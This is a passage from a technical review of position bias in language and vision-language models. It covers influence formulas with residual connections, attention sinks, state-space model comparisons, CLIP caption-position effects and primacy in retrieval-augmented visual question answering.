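With a = 1/2, two layers give N² = ¼(I + 2M + M²). The last token's share is now ¼ × (1 + 0.5 + 0.063), or 0.391, and the first token's is ¼ × (0 + 0.5 + 0.521), or 0.255. The 1 in the last token's sum comes from the route that bypasses attention in both layers, which only the last token has. In order, the four shares are 0.255, 0.193, 0.161 and 0.391. They form a lopsided U with its lowest point at the third token.

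Repeating the calculation with six layers shows how much depends on a.

| Layers | Share from attention (a) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (no residual) | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 | Primacy |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 | U |
| 6 | 1 (no residual) | 0.957 | 0.039 | 0.003 | 0.000 | Primacy |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.670 | 0.186 | 0.085 | 0.060 | Primacy |
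| 6 | 0.1 | 0.151 | 0.118 | 0.104 | 0.626 | U |

At a = 0.5 the U disappears by the sixth layer, because the part of the last token's vector that bypasses attention in every layer has shrunk to 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent. At a = 0.1 that part is still 53 per cent and the U remains. A residual connection therefore produces a U only if the change attention makes in each layer is small enough for the number of layers.

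### The formula for long prompts

For long prompts, Chowdhury replaces the token's number with its position x as a fraction of the prompt, so that x is close to 0 at the start and 1 at the last token. The influence then becomes a density, written ρ(x), which would equal 1 everywhere if all positions had the same influence. For H layers of attention without residual connections, the density is

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

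With one layer this is flat. With two or more it rises without limit towards the start of the prompt and falls to zero at the end. Adding residual connections gives

ρ(x) = (1 − a)^H δ(1 − x) + Σ (H choose r) (1 − a)^(H−r) a^r (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r − 1)!

where the sum runs from r = 1 to r = H. The symbol δ stands for a spike at the last token, whose height comes from the route that bypasses attention in every layer. Each term of the sum covers the routes that go through attention in exactly r layers and through the residual connection in the others.

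To test the formula, Chowdhury gave random weights to a 24-layer Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters and used gradients to measure the influence of each position in prompts of 2,048 tokens. Influence was high at the start of the prompt, low after that, and spiked at the last token. The rank correlation between the measured profile and the formula was 0.99, where 1 means that both rank the positions in the same order. Removing RoPE from the model hardly changed the profile, and the rank correlation between the two versions was also 0.99. Untrained GPT-2 models, which don't use RoPE, also had a U-shaped profile.

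RoPE makes no difference here because the queries and keys are random. Rotating a random vector gives another random vector, so the scores stay close to zero and the attention stays even. This rules out RoPE as the source of the U in an untrained network, but RoPE could still affect a trained one, whose queries and keys are no longer random. The high rank correlation is limited evidence for the formula because it compares only the order of the values. The formula's curve falls from the first token to the next-to-last, so any measured curve that does the same will match its order almost perfectly, however deep or shallow the middle is.

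### How low is the middle?

Chowdhury describes the middle of the prompt as a "factorial dead zone" whose influence is of the order of 1/(H − 1)!, or about 4 × 10⁻²³ for H = 24 layers. The formula without residual connections gives values this small, but the formula with them does not, because its terms have different factorials.

The term for r = 1 covers the routes that go through attention in a single layer. Its factorial is 0!, which equals 1, and its power of ln 1/x is also 1, which leaves

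H × a × (1 − a)^(H−1)

The term for a single attention layer is the same at every position, so it sets a minimum influence for the whole prompt. With 24 layers and a = 0.1, that minimum is 0.21, about a fifth of what each position would have if influence were spread evenly. The terms for two or more attention layers raise the density at the exact middle of the prompt to 0.46. Even with a = 0.5, where most of the influence has moved to the start, the density in the middle is about 0.0001, more than 10¹⁸ times the factorial figure. Chowdhury acknowledges that the mixed routes lift the middle above zero but still describes it as a factorial dead zone. The highest influence measured in the untrained model was only about 100 times the lowest, which doesn't support that description either.

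The formula also accounts poorly for the recency end of the U. Apart from the spike, every term stays flat or falls as x increases, so the formula gives a recency advantage to only one token. In the twenty-document experiment, the question came last, so the spike would not have covered any of the documents. Among the documents, the formula predicts only primacy, and the last document has no advantage over the tenth.

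Trained models have a wider region of recency. In the trained version of the same Qwen2 model, Chowdhury found that the spike spread over the last 10 to 15 per cent of the tokens, and that sharp peaks appeared at the boundaries between documents joined without a marker. The ratio between the highest and lowest influence rose from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury takes the survival of the U as a sign that ordinary training doesn't overcome the structure. But a tenfold change means that training reshapes the profile considerably, and some of the recency may be useful, because the last few words of a text are usually the best guide to the next one.

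Chowdhury also argues that training is slow to strengthen the influence of tokens in the middle, because tokens with little influence on the output receive only small corrections. As evidence, Chowdhury reports that when a new network was trained for 100 steps on 50 documents, the dip in the middle deepened relative to the last token. That run was far too short to show what full training would do.

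### Mixing measured layer by layer

Herasimchyk and colleagues start from the same combination of attention and residual connections, but they measure the share of attention separately in every layer of a trained model. They write layer t as

R_t = (1 − λ_t)I + λ_t A_t

where A_t holds the layer's average attention pattern and λ_t (lambda) is its share from attention, the counterpart of Chowdhury's a. Multiplying the matrices for all the layers gives a predicted influence for each position.

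They compute λ from the sizes of three vectors: the one that enters the layer, the one that attention adds and the one that leaves:

λ = (size leaving + size added − size entering) / (2 × size leaving)

In the earlier example, "jumps" entered a layer as 30, attention added 21.5, and the word left as 51.5. The formula gives λ = (51.5 + 21.5 − 30) / 103, or 0.42, the fraction of the result that came from attention. λ is lower when the added vector partly cancels the one that entered. The calculation uses no measurements of influence, so the researchers can compare its predictions with influence measured separately.

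Their theory contains three forces:

- **The causal mask pushes influence towards the start.** With each added layer, the share held by the first k tokens can rise or stay the same, but never fall.
- **Residual connections push it towards the end.** Lowering λ in any layer leaves more of the influence with recent tokens.
- **A positional encoding that favors nearby tokens also pushes it towards the end,** and this effect builds up over the layers.

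The proofs assume that a later token never gives more of its attention to the first k tokens than an earlier token does. This is nearly true of the measured attention patterns. In the models with RoPE, 0.42 per cent of the comparisons violated this assumption, and by tiny amounts.

These forces don't guarantee a U-shaped pattern of influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token example in which the second token attends almost entirely to itself and the third almost entirely to the second. The example satisfies their assumptions, but the middle token dominates, with the three tokens having influences of about 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14. Huan and Yuan's *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) treats the layers as a continuous flow and reaches a similar conclusion. In its analysis, the mask can strengthen the influence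 of the start and residual connections can carry a bias toward the end, but neither alone guarantees a U.

The theory also revises the collapse that Wu and colleagues proved. In an infinitely deep network, influence collapses onto the first token only if the λ values of all the layers add up to infinity, as they do for any constant λ above zero. If λ is 1/2 in the first layer, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, the sum is 1, and the last token keeps at least 29 per cent of the influence however many layers follow. A real model has a few dozen layers, so its sum is always finite, and the shape of its profile has to be worked out from measured values of λ rather than from the theorem.

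### Predictions and measurements

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested ten trained models, with 3 to 176 billion parameters, on three collections of text. For each of the 30 combinations, they compared the predicted influence profile with the profile measured by gradients. They defined the distance between two profiles as how far influence would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the prompt's length. In a prompt of 256 tokens, a distance of 0.62 means moving the influence by about 158 tokens on average.

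They made each prediction in three ways: without residual connections, with λ fixed at one half, and with each layer's measured λ. The table gives the mean distances. Each of the two lower rows covers the ten models on one collection of text.

| Measured influence | No residual | λ fixed at ½ | Measured λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, 256 tokens (30 comparisons) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Blanking out tokens, 256 tokens | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
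| Gradients, 2,048 tokens | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

The measured λ reduced the mean distance from 0.62 to 0.09 and gave the closest prediction in all 30 comparisons. The remaining error is not much larger than the average difference of 0.06 between the two ways of measuring influence. With 2,048 tokens, the advantage over a fixed λ was large in the deepest models but very small in some others, such as BLOOM-7B, where the distances were 0.14 and 0.15.

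The result depends on how λ is calculated. A simpler formula divides the size of the added vector by the combined size of the added and entering vectors. With that formula, the mean distance on one of the collections was 0.24 instead of 0.10, and in the largest Qwen2.5 model it was 0.48 instead of 0.12. The mixing idea clearly improves on a theory without residual connections, but part of the close fit comes from choosing a good formula for λ.

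As a stronger test, Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted how changing the strength of attention would shift the influence of the first and last 26 tokens. They then multiplied the output of attention by 0.8 or 1.2 in every layer of six models. They got the direction right in all 24 cases, although four of the measured shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. Their predictions of size were less accurate. In MPT-7B, they predicted that weakening attention would raise the share of the last 26 tokens by 8.9 percentage points, but it rose by 1.6. They suggest that later layers adjust to the change, an adjustment their calculation leaves out.

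### From the bottom layer to the top

Rahimi and colleagues used their sliding ten-word window to measure how much each position's vector in every layer of four models contributed to the next-word prediction. If all positions mattered equally, the last two words would have 20 per cent of the importance. In the early layers they had 30 to 40 per cent, and their share grew with each layer until, in the last one, the final word had nearly all the importance. The first two words' share was highest in the early layers, at over 25 per cent in Llama 3 and GPT-Neo, and then fell.

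This is consistent with the finding by Wu and colleagues that depth strengthens primacy. They considered all the layers that an input token's influence passes through, while Rahimi and colleagues looked at the vectors partway up, whose influence passes through only the remaining layers. In the four-token example with six layers and a = 0.5, the vectors entering the first layer have influences of 0.670, 0.186, 0.085 and 0.060 on the result. The vectors entering the fifth layer have only two layers left, so their influences are 0.255, 0.193, 0.161 and 0.391. After the last layer, only the last vector counts. By then it contains information from the earlier tokens, so a high share for the last position in the top layers doesn't mean that the start of the text had no influence.

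The recency effect was also stronger for words such as "the" and "of" than for nouns and verbs, which kept more of their importance when they came early in the window. If structure alone determined influence, every word in the same position would have the same influence, so this difference must come from what the models have learned.

### The dispute over what counts as structure

Chowdhury objects that the theory of Herasimchyk and colleagues is "partially circular". They attribute the U to the network's structure, but they take λ from trained models, so their prediction already includes some effects of training. The objection is strongest for models with RoPE. For models with ALiBi, the researchers could set all content scores to zero and keep only the mask and the distance penalty. With RoPE, this would also remove the position signal, so they used the trained network's attention patterns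 and values, averaged over many texts. The ALiBi predictions are therefore better evidence about structure, although they still rely on a λ shaped by training.

Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that Chowdhury's calculation is a special case of theirs, with even attention and the same λ in every layer. In a long prompt, Chowdhury's calculation gives a falling curve and a spike on one token, not the broad U that they measured in trained models. They add that any constant share from attention leads to collapse if the network is deep enough, as the six-layer example with a = 0.5 begins to show. Their test with λ fixed at one half supports this criticism, since it missed the measured profiles by 0.60 on average. However, that test used the attention patterns of trained or ALiBi models, not completely even attention.

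Both objections are sound. Chowdhury shows that a network with random weights already favors the first tokens and the last one. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that the broad U in a trained network follows closely from how much each layer mixes its tokens. Neither result explains why training produces those amounts of mixing. Calling the trained U strictly structural would require showing that the same amounts arise whatever the training data contain.

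Chowdhury also cautions that the gradient measure doesn't directly show how well a model retrieves information. Results for Qwen3-8B support this. The base version's influence measurements form a clear U, yet the model's position gap in English was only 3.5 points in the twenty-document test by Li and colleagues. The comparison is loose, because one study used ordinary text of 256 tokens and the other used questions with documents. Still, a model whose influence curve is U-shaped can evidently answer well using information from the middle of a prompt. A small influence may be enough if the passage is relevant and the model has learned to find it.

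### Networks without attention

If the causal mask and attention cause primacy, a model without attention might not show it. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) ran the ten-document version of the 2023 test on a transformer, Pythia-2.8B, and two state-space models of about the same size, Mamba and Mamba-2. All three had trained on the same collection of text. A state-space model reads the text in order and updates a fixed-size summary of it, called the state, at every token. Later tokens can draw on earlier ones only through this summary.

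Using 800 questions, the researchers measured primacy as accuracy at the start minus accuracy in the middle, and recency as accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle. The first two columns of figures are percentage accuracies, and the last two are differences in percentage points.

| Model | Type | No gold passage | Gold passage alone | Primacy | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 9.1 | 64.0 | +5.2 | +7.5 |
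| Mamba-2.8B | State-space | 11.5 | 61.5 | −0.1 | +7.7 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | State-space | 12.8 | 61.9 | −1.8 | +10.5 |

All three models did better with the gold passage at the end than in the middle, but only the transformer also did better with it at the start. This difference between the models is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. It also doesn't simply reflect a difference in ability, because the models scored about the same when given only the gold passage.

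The state-space models also pass information only forwards, from earlier text to later text, but they show no primacy. This suggests that forward movement isn't enough to produce it. The result is compatible with the theorem of Wu and colleagues, which requires every earlier token to keep at least some minimum weight. Attention guarantees such a minimum, while a state of fixed size can let old text fade almost completely. This fading could also explain why text at the end has more influence in these models.

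The comparison doesn't isolate attention as the cause, because the transformer also differs from the other two models in its number of layers and in how it encodes position. Behera and colleagues repeated the test with five pairs of models of different sizes and found a gap in primacy of 5 to 7 points in the three larger pairs and almost none in the two smallest. The small models could hardly do the task. The smallest transformer answered only 0.9 per cent of the questions even when it had the gold passage alone, so its flat curve is not evidence about the effect of position.

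A closer comparison used two Nvidia models with 8 billion parameters, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid with a few attention layers. Both had the same training data, tokenizer, depth and handling of position. Primacy was 0.8 points in the pure model and 2.7 points in the hybrid. The difference of 1.9 points is in the direction the theory predicts, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 4.4, so there may be no real difference.

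Changing the prompt had as large an effect as changing the network. In a test with 200 questions, a state-space model, which has no attention, showed no primacy (an advantage for text at the start) when the question came only after the documents, but 10.3 points of it when the question came both before and after them. For the transformer, which does have attention, a different prompt template cut primacy from 7.0 points to 0.5. Behera and colleagues treat all these results as exploratory and have set aside another 1,855 questions to confirm them. They propose training transformers, state-space models and hybrids on the same data with the same handling of position to test directly what attention contributes.

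## Models trained on list recall and on short captions

Position bias may come from a network's structure, from its training, or from both. If it came only from structure, two copies of the same network would have the same bias whatever they had learned. But models could also learn the bias because their training makes some positions more useful than others. Chowdhury's network had a U-shaped influence curve before any training, but that doesn't show how far training can reshape the curve. Researchers have examined this with lists of random words, which let them control how often each position matters, and with models that match captions to images.

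### Remembering 64 words

In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained three causal transformers on tasks that psychologists use to study human memory. The models were GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, all starting from random weights. Each example was a list of 64 random nouns, so no part of the list was more informative than another.

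In free recall, the model had to output all the words in any order. In running span, it had to output the last n words, where n was a random number from 1 to 7. The chance that these included the kth word from the end was (8 − k)/7 for k from 1 to 7. The last word was always required, the seventh from the end was required one time in seven, and none of the first 57 were ever required. In a combined task, the model had to give both answers for the same list.

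| Task | Words requested | GPT-2 Small and Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | All 64 | Nearly perfect, starting from the first words | Same |
| Running span | The last 1 to 7 | Recency | Recency |
| Combined | All 64, and the last 1 to 7 again | U-shaped accuracy curve | Nearly perfect, starting from either end |

In free recall, the models showed primacy only in a limited sense. They recalled almost every word, so their accuracy hardly varied by position, but they tended to start with the first words and continue in list order. This order was not in the training answers, because the researchers had shuffled the words in them. A model that matched those answers would be equally likely to start with any word in the list.

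The recency effect in running span follows almost directly from the task, because a model that answered every request perfectly would output the last word seven times as often as the seventh word from the end.

After training on the combined task, which requires the last word twice and a word in the middle once, both GPT-2 models had a U-shaped curve in their free-recall answers, even though the free-recall half of the task gave every word equal importance. Practice on the end of the list had changed how they recalled the whole list. Salvatore and colleagues propose that pretraining on ordinary text has a similar effect, because it mixes predictions that depend on the last few words with predictions that depend on much earlier ones.

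The researchers also tried a task closer to ordinary next-word prediction. The model read 64 random symbols, then saw a short stretch of them again and had to predict the symbols that followed. When the stretches came from anywhere in the list, or mostly from the end, accuracy was near its maximum. When training combined the two kinds of sampling, the GPT-2 models again showed a clear U-shaped curve and Llama showed a slight one. The researchers link Llama's flatter curves to its greater complexity, but GPT-2 Large isn't much smaller, and the two models also encode position differently.

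### The same lists in other networks

To find the source of the preference for the first words, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of network on free recall. One was T5, an encoder-decoder model whose encoder reads the list without a causal mask and whose separate decoder writes the answer. Its accuracy curve was flat, and it was about equally likely to start from any word. The other was a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a running summary. It started from the first word and recalled the beginning of the list best.

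The researchers conclude that primacy requires both a task in which the whole list matters and a network that processes its input in one direction. The T5 result is consistent with the 2023 document test, in which Flan-UL2, another encoder-decoder, had a small gap on short prompts. The recurrent network's result is harder to reconcile with those of the state-space models tested by Behera and colleagues, which also process input in one direction but showed no primacy when they answered questions about documents. The tasks may explain the difference, since one requires the model to reproduce a whole list and the other to find a single fact.

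### How close is the analogy with human memory?

People who hear a list of words and repeat it in any order also remember the beginning and end best, as the psychologist Bennet Murdock found in experiments in 1962. Like the models, they tend to recall neighboring words one after another.

Models resemble people less closely when both do the same task. In free recall, people show the full U-shaped curve, while the models showed only a preference for starting at the beginning and needed extra training on the end of the list before recency appeared. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that people's recency may come from everyday life. They cite research showing that the human forgetting curve matches how soon information in news articles and emails becomes relevant again. On this view, daily life trains people to favor recent items, as the running span task trained the models. This is plausible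 but hard to test, because researchers can't retrain a person from scratch on different experiences.

The human and model curves also measure different failures. A person has to hold the words in memory, while a transformer still has the whole list in its prompt when it answers, so if it misses a word in the middle, it has failed to find the word, not to store it. The analogy therefore supports the idea that similar demands can lead to similar curves, but it is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

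### Attention sinks

Salvatore and colleagues also connect primacy to attention sinks, which are early tokens, often the first, that draw a large share of attention regardless of their content. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2024) named them in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while looking for a way to run models on endless conversations. To save memory, they had Llama-2-13B keep the keys and values of only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but their content hardly mattered.

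Xiao and colleagues trace this to the rule that attention weights must add up to one. An attention head often has nothing relevant to attend to, but it must still distribute all its weight among the tokens. If 1,000 tokens all score 0, the head averages their values. If one scores 10 instead, it receives 96 per cent of the weight, and if its value is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the result. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this explanation. In its experiments, sinks appeared during pretraining, but none formed in models of up to a billion parameters whose attention weights didn't have to add up to one.

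Researchers disagree about how useful sinks are. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks, like residual connections, keep the tokens' vectors from becoming too alike. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that many heads with sinks may be expendable, but notes that a model trained with a start token can do much worse without it.

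*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed tests, for which the team trained 7-billion-parameter models. The sink ratio, a measure of how common sinks are, was 46 per cent in the ordinary model. Adding a gate, a learned control that lets a head output almost nothing, reduced it to 4.5 per cent. Perplexity barely changed, from 10.1 to 10.0, so another component can serve the same function as sinks equally well.

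Training also determines whether sinks form. When Sun and colleagues stopped scoring predictions in the first 1,024 or 2,048 positions of each text, the sink ratio fell to between 1 and 13 per cent. They conclude that sinks mainly help a head ignore distant text when only nearby text is useful. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) found a similar effect in models with about a million parameters. The first token received 31.6 per cent of the attention when training scored every prediction and 4.9 per cent when it scored only the final answer.

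### Do sinks cause primacy?

Salvatore and colleagues tested the connection by disrupting attention in whole layers where a head gave the first token more than 80 per cent of its attention on average. In free recall, accuracy fell across the whole list, but most for the first word. In the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve, and Llama did worse only near the start. Performance on running span did not change significantly.

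This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers intervened. As a check, they disrupted attention at other positions in GPT-2 Small, which harmed recall only of nearby words. But disrupting a whole layer also affects everything else it does, so primacy may have disappeared either because the sinks were gone or because the models had lost some of their ability to search the list. Accuracy fell across the whole list, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

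Attention sinks also formed in the running-span models, which showed recency but no primacy, so a sink isn't enough to make a model favor early content. In an ordinary prompt, the sink is often a start marker or the first word of the instructions, and the first document may begin dozens of tokens later, so attention to the sink is not attention to that document. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) cites an argument that attention to the first tokens contributes to a U-shaped attention curve, but attention alone doesn't determine accuracy.

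A better test would train a model with gates, so that sinks never form, and then measure its accuracy by position. Rizwan and colleagues attempted this and report that sinks and position bias changed independently, but their result is weak evidence. After such short training, the gate was mostly open and didn't clearly reduce the sink. The models also answered only about 30 per cent of questions correctly, while picking a value from the prompt at random would have scored 25 per cent.

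### "This is a photo."

The training data of a large language model are too varied for anyone to say exactly what the model must learn to do with text at each position. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is a simpler case. Its text encoder and image encoder each turn their input into a single vector. Training makes the vectors of an image and its caption similar and those of mismatched pairs dissimilar. To find the picture that a caption describes, a program picks the image whose vector is closest to the caption's. CLIP accepts 77 tokens of text, but most of its training captions were single sentences. Captions in COCO, a standard collection of images with single-sentence captions, average about 13 tokens. The later positions in the text encoder therefore rarely held any text during training.

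Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, tested what happens when text moves into those positions. They took the first two sentences of detailed captions from the DOCCI collection and put one to five copies of "This is a photo." in front of them. The added sentence pushes the description back without helping to tell one picture from another. Retrieval got worse in all four models: OpenAI's CLIP, the OpenCLIP version of it, and Google's SigLIP and SigLIP2. The two Google models were the best without the added sentences, but their retrieval dropped sharply after one or two copies, and with more copies they lost their lead.

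Part of the loss with five copies may instead occur because the copies push the end of longer captions past the model's token limit. The two sentences average 44 tokens in SigLIP, which accepts only 64. One or two copies should leave enough room for most captions. Swapping the two sentences adds no text, so it avoids this problem, yet it also lowered DOCCI accuracy in all four models, by 8.5 points in SigLIP2. On Urban1k, a collection of street scenes, the same swap barely affected OpenAI's CLIP.

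SigLIP was among the models most sensitive to position, even though its text encoder has no causal mask. A causal mask therefore can't be necessary for primacy in these encoders.

### The summary sentence

Longer training captions don't necessarily solve the problem. Long-CLIP extends the text window to 248 tokens and continues CLIP's training on detailed captions, but these usually open with a one-sentence summary of the picture. Lavoie and colleagues found that an image's vector was on average closer to the vector of the summary alone (similarity 0.320) than to that of the full caption (0.308). A model can therefore do well in training while making little use of the later sentences.

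They trained a new version, DeBias-CLIP, on both the full captions and altered ones. To alter a caption, they removed the summary, kept a random selection of the other sentences, and added blank tokens in front to push the text into later positions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy DeBias-CLIP and three other models for long captions lost when they had to find DOCCI images from altered captions.

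| Model | Distinctive feature | Summary swapped with fourth sentence | Summary removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP | Trains on full captions and on summaries | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| SmartCLIP | Cuts captions at random but keeps the summary | 6.9 | 15.9 |
| TULIP | Uses RoPE in the text encoder | 7.3 | 16.1 |
| DeBias-CLIP | Adds captions without the summary | 2.0 | 12.1 |

The swap column is the better measure of position bias, because removing the summary also removes information. DeBias-CLIP has the same network design as Long-CLIP but lost less than a quarter as much from the swap, which is strong evidence that the training captions cause much of the bias. SigLIP and SigLIP2 lost more after training with the same method, at 6.1 and 6.5 points. Lavoie and colleagues think these larger losses may come from the models' original training.

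### One piece of a caption at a time

The first sentence of a caption has both the best position and the most useful content. Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, separated the effects of position and content by dividing each Urban1k caption into six segments. They took one segment, moved it through all six positions, and filled the other positions with blank tokens. Each segment worked best at the start, even if it came from the end of the original caption. Using dummy Latin text instead of blanks gave a similar result.

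They then trained a version of Long-CLIP on captions with their sentences in random order. If models favored the start only because the best sentence was usually there, this should have removed the bias.

| Training captions | First segment at the start | First segment at the end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.581 | 0.278 | 0.303 |
| Shuffled sentences | 0.581 | 0.382 | 0.199 |

The figures are the fraction of captions for which the model ranked the right image first. Shuffling reduced the drop by about a third. Wu and Albreiki conclude that the order of information in captions explains only part of the bias. But the remaining two thirds may also be learned. Long-CLIP starts from a CLIP model that had already trained on 400 million image-text pairs, mostly with short captions, and the shuffling affected only the additional training.

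### Positional encoding and the loss function

CLIP learns a separate vector for every text position, and the vectors for late positions get little training if captions are short. This explanation of position bias involves both the data and the positional encoding. RoPE has no separate vector for each position to train, so one might expect a model that uses it to have less bias.

The evidence on RoPE is contradictory. TULIP, which uses it, was slightly less sensitive than Long-CLIP to swapped sentences. But when Wu and Albreiki put a caption's first segment among blanks and moved it from first to third place, TULIP's accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.065, while Long-CLIP's fell only from 0.582 to 0.485. They conclude that CLIP's original encoding reduces the bias. However, TULIP is larger and was trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoding. A lone segment among blanks is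 also an unusual input, and TULIP may handle it badly for reasons that have little to do with ordinary captions.

The effect of the loss function, which measures a model's errors during training, is equally hard to isolate. CLIP's loss compares each caption with all the images in a batch, while SigLIP's scores each pair separately. Both text encoders favor the start of the text, so this bias doesn't depend on CLIP's loss. CLIP's image encoder favors both ends of the image, while SigLIP's favors mainly the beginning. Wu and Albreiki attribute this difference to the loss, but the two models also had different training data.

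A comparison of image networks gives clearer evidence that training as a whole affects position bias. Wu and Albreiki moved one piece of an image around while masking the rest. ResNet-50, a network without attention, classified images about equally well wherever the piece was if it had been trained only on images. CLIP's version of ResNet-50 did better when the piece was at the beginning or end. That version also replaces the final averaging step with an attention layer, so training is not the only difference, but the researchers found a similar contrast between two image transformers.

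### Separating a structural cause from a learned one

An experiment has to vary the network and the training independently to separate their effects on position bias. The studies of lists and captions together cover four combinations of network and training, but they use different models and tasks.

| Text network | Positions that mattered in training | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, causal mask | All equally | Starts from the first words |
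| GPT-2, causal mask | The last seven | Recency |
| T5, no causal mask | All equally | None |
| SigLIP, no causal mask | Mostly the early ones | Strong primacy |

SigLIP shows primacy without a causal mask, so the mask can't be the only cause. Training can't be the only cause either, because GPT-2 starts from the first words of a list even when every word counts equally. Either cause can apparently produce primacy without the other, and training that rewards only the end can outweigh the mask's bias towards the start.

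The evidence is weaker for large language models, since the base and instruction-tuned versions of MPT-30B shared the same pretraining. A direct test would pretrain identical networks on three versions of the same documents, with the important information near the start, near the end or evenly spread. The bias would be mostly learned if each network's accuracy across positions matched the placement of information in its training documents, and mostly structural if all three networks had the same accuracy curve. A version of this test with caption models would take less compute, since a researcher could train an encoder from scratch on shuffled captions, which would also remove the influence of CLIP's earlier training.

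## Retrieved passages for a question about an image

Some questions about a picture need facts that the picture doesn't contain, such as which company operates the railway station in a photograph. To answer them, a VLM can work with a retriever that searches Wikipedia for passages related to both the photograph and the question. In June 2026, researchers published a controlled test of three such models and found strong primacy. Accuracy was by far the highest when the gold passage came first, and about equally low when it came in the middle or at the end. The researchers call this effect "Lost at the End". It differs from the U-shaped curve in the twenty-document test, although the prompts are similar except for the added image.

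### Ten passages and a photograph

The researchers tested the three models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on 496 questions from the InfoSeek collection and 500 from Encyclopedic-VQA (E-VQA), whose photographs show plants, animals and landmarks.

Each prompt contained the image, then the question, then ten numbered passages. The researchers instructed the model to use the passages and reply with a short phrase. The nine distractors were the retriever's highest-ranked passages that didn't count as correct. The researchers put the gold passage in first, fifth or tenth place and kept the distractors in the same order.

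Every question appeared in all three versions, which allowed a paired comparison. A question scores 1 if the model answered it correctly with the gold passage first but not last, −1 if the reverse was true, and 0 if both versions had the same result. The average score is the accuracy gap between first and last place. To estimate its uncertainty, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples of the questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the gap for each. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the confidence interval. Pairing gives a more precise estimate than comparing two separate groups of questions, because a hard question is hard in every version.

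The table gives accuracy in per cent and, in the last column, the difference in percentage points.

| Model | Questions | Gold passage alone | Gold 1st of 10 | 5th | 10th | First minus last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InfoSeek | 54.4 | 45.2 | 32.3 | 28.6 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | E-VQA | 70.2 | 63.2 | 38.6 | 36.8 | 26.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | InfoSeek | 50.2 | 40.1 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
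| InternVL3-8B | E-VQA | 69.7 | 59.1 | 36.5 | 35.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | InfoSeek | 58.7 | 51.6 | 33.9 | 35.5 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | E-VQA | 72.2 | 65.6 | 44.4 | 47.4 | 18.2 |

Scores were 16 to 26 points higher with the gold passage first than with it last in all six combinations of model and question set. The largest gap, 26.4 points, has a confidence interval of 22.2 to 30.6, and all six intervals lie at least 7 points above zero. Adding nine distractors after the gold passage lowered scores by 7 to 11 points, and moving the gold passage behind them lowered scores much more. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, most of the drop in Claude-1.3's scores came from adding documents, and their order had little effect.

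Only Qwen3-VL-8B on E-VQA clearly recovered accuracy when the gold passage came last. Its accuracy was 3.0 points higher with the gold passage tenth than fifth, and with twenty passages it was 5.2 points higher with the gold passage last than in the middle. The interval for the first difference barely excludes zero, but the interval for the second is 2.6 to 8.0. Accuracy was still far lower with the gold passage last than first. The researchers do not explain this exception.

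The advantage of first place held at every size of Qwen2.5-VL tested, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, but on InfoSeek it fell from 16.5 points in the 7-billion-parameter version to 10.5 in the largest. The experiment included no proprietary models and no prompts with more than twenty passages.

### Answers copied from the wrong passage

One InfoSeek question is about who operates Dresden's main railway station. When the gold passage was in tenth place, the model answered with an operator of the Munich underground, apparently taken from the top-ranked distractor, a passage about Munich.

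To see how common such errors were, the researchers searched the passages for the text of each wrong answer by Qwen2.5-VL-7B on InfoSeek. When the gold passage came first, 30.1 per cent of the wrong answers appeared in a distractor but not in the gold passage. This share rose to 53.3 per cent when the gold passage was fifth and 56.5 per cent when it was tenth. The share that appeared only in the gold passage, where the model presumably had the right text but picked the wrong detail, fell from 36.4 to 13.8 per cent. A matching string doesn't prove where an answer came from, but the trend suggests that the model relied on the wrong passage more often when the gold passage came later.

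### Removing the image

To check whether the effect requires an image, the researchers first gave the three models 500 text-only questions from the 2023 experiment. The first position still beat the last, but only by 5.2 to 7.4 points. They concluded that images make primacy 2.2 to 4.5 times as strong. Reviewers objected that the test changed the questions and passages as well as removing the image.

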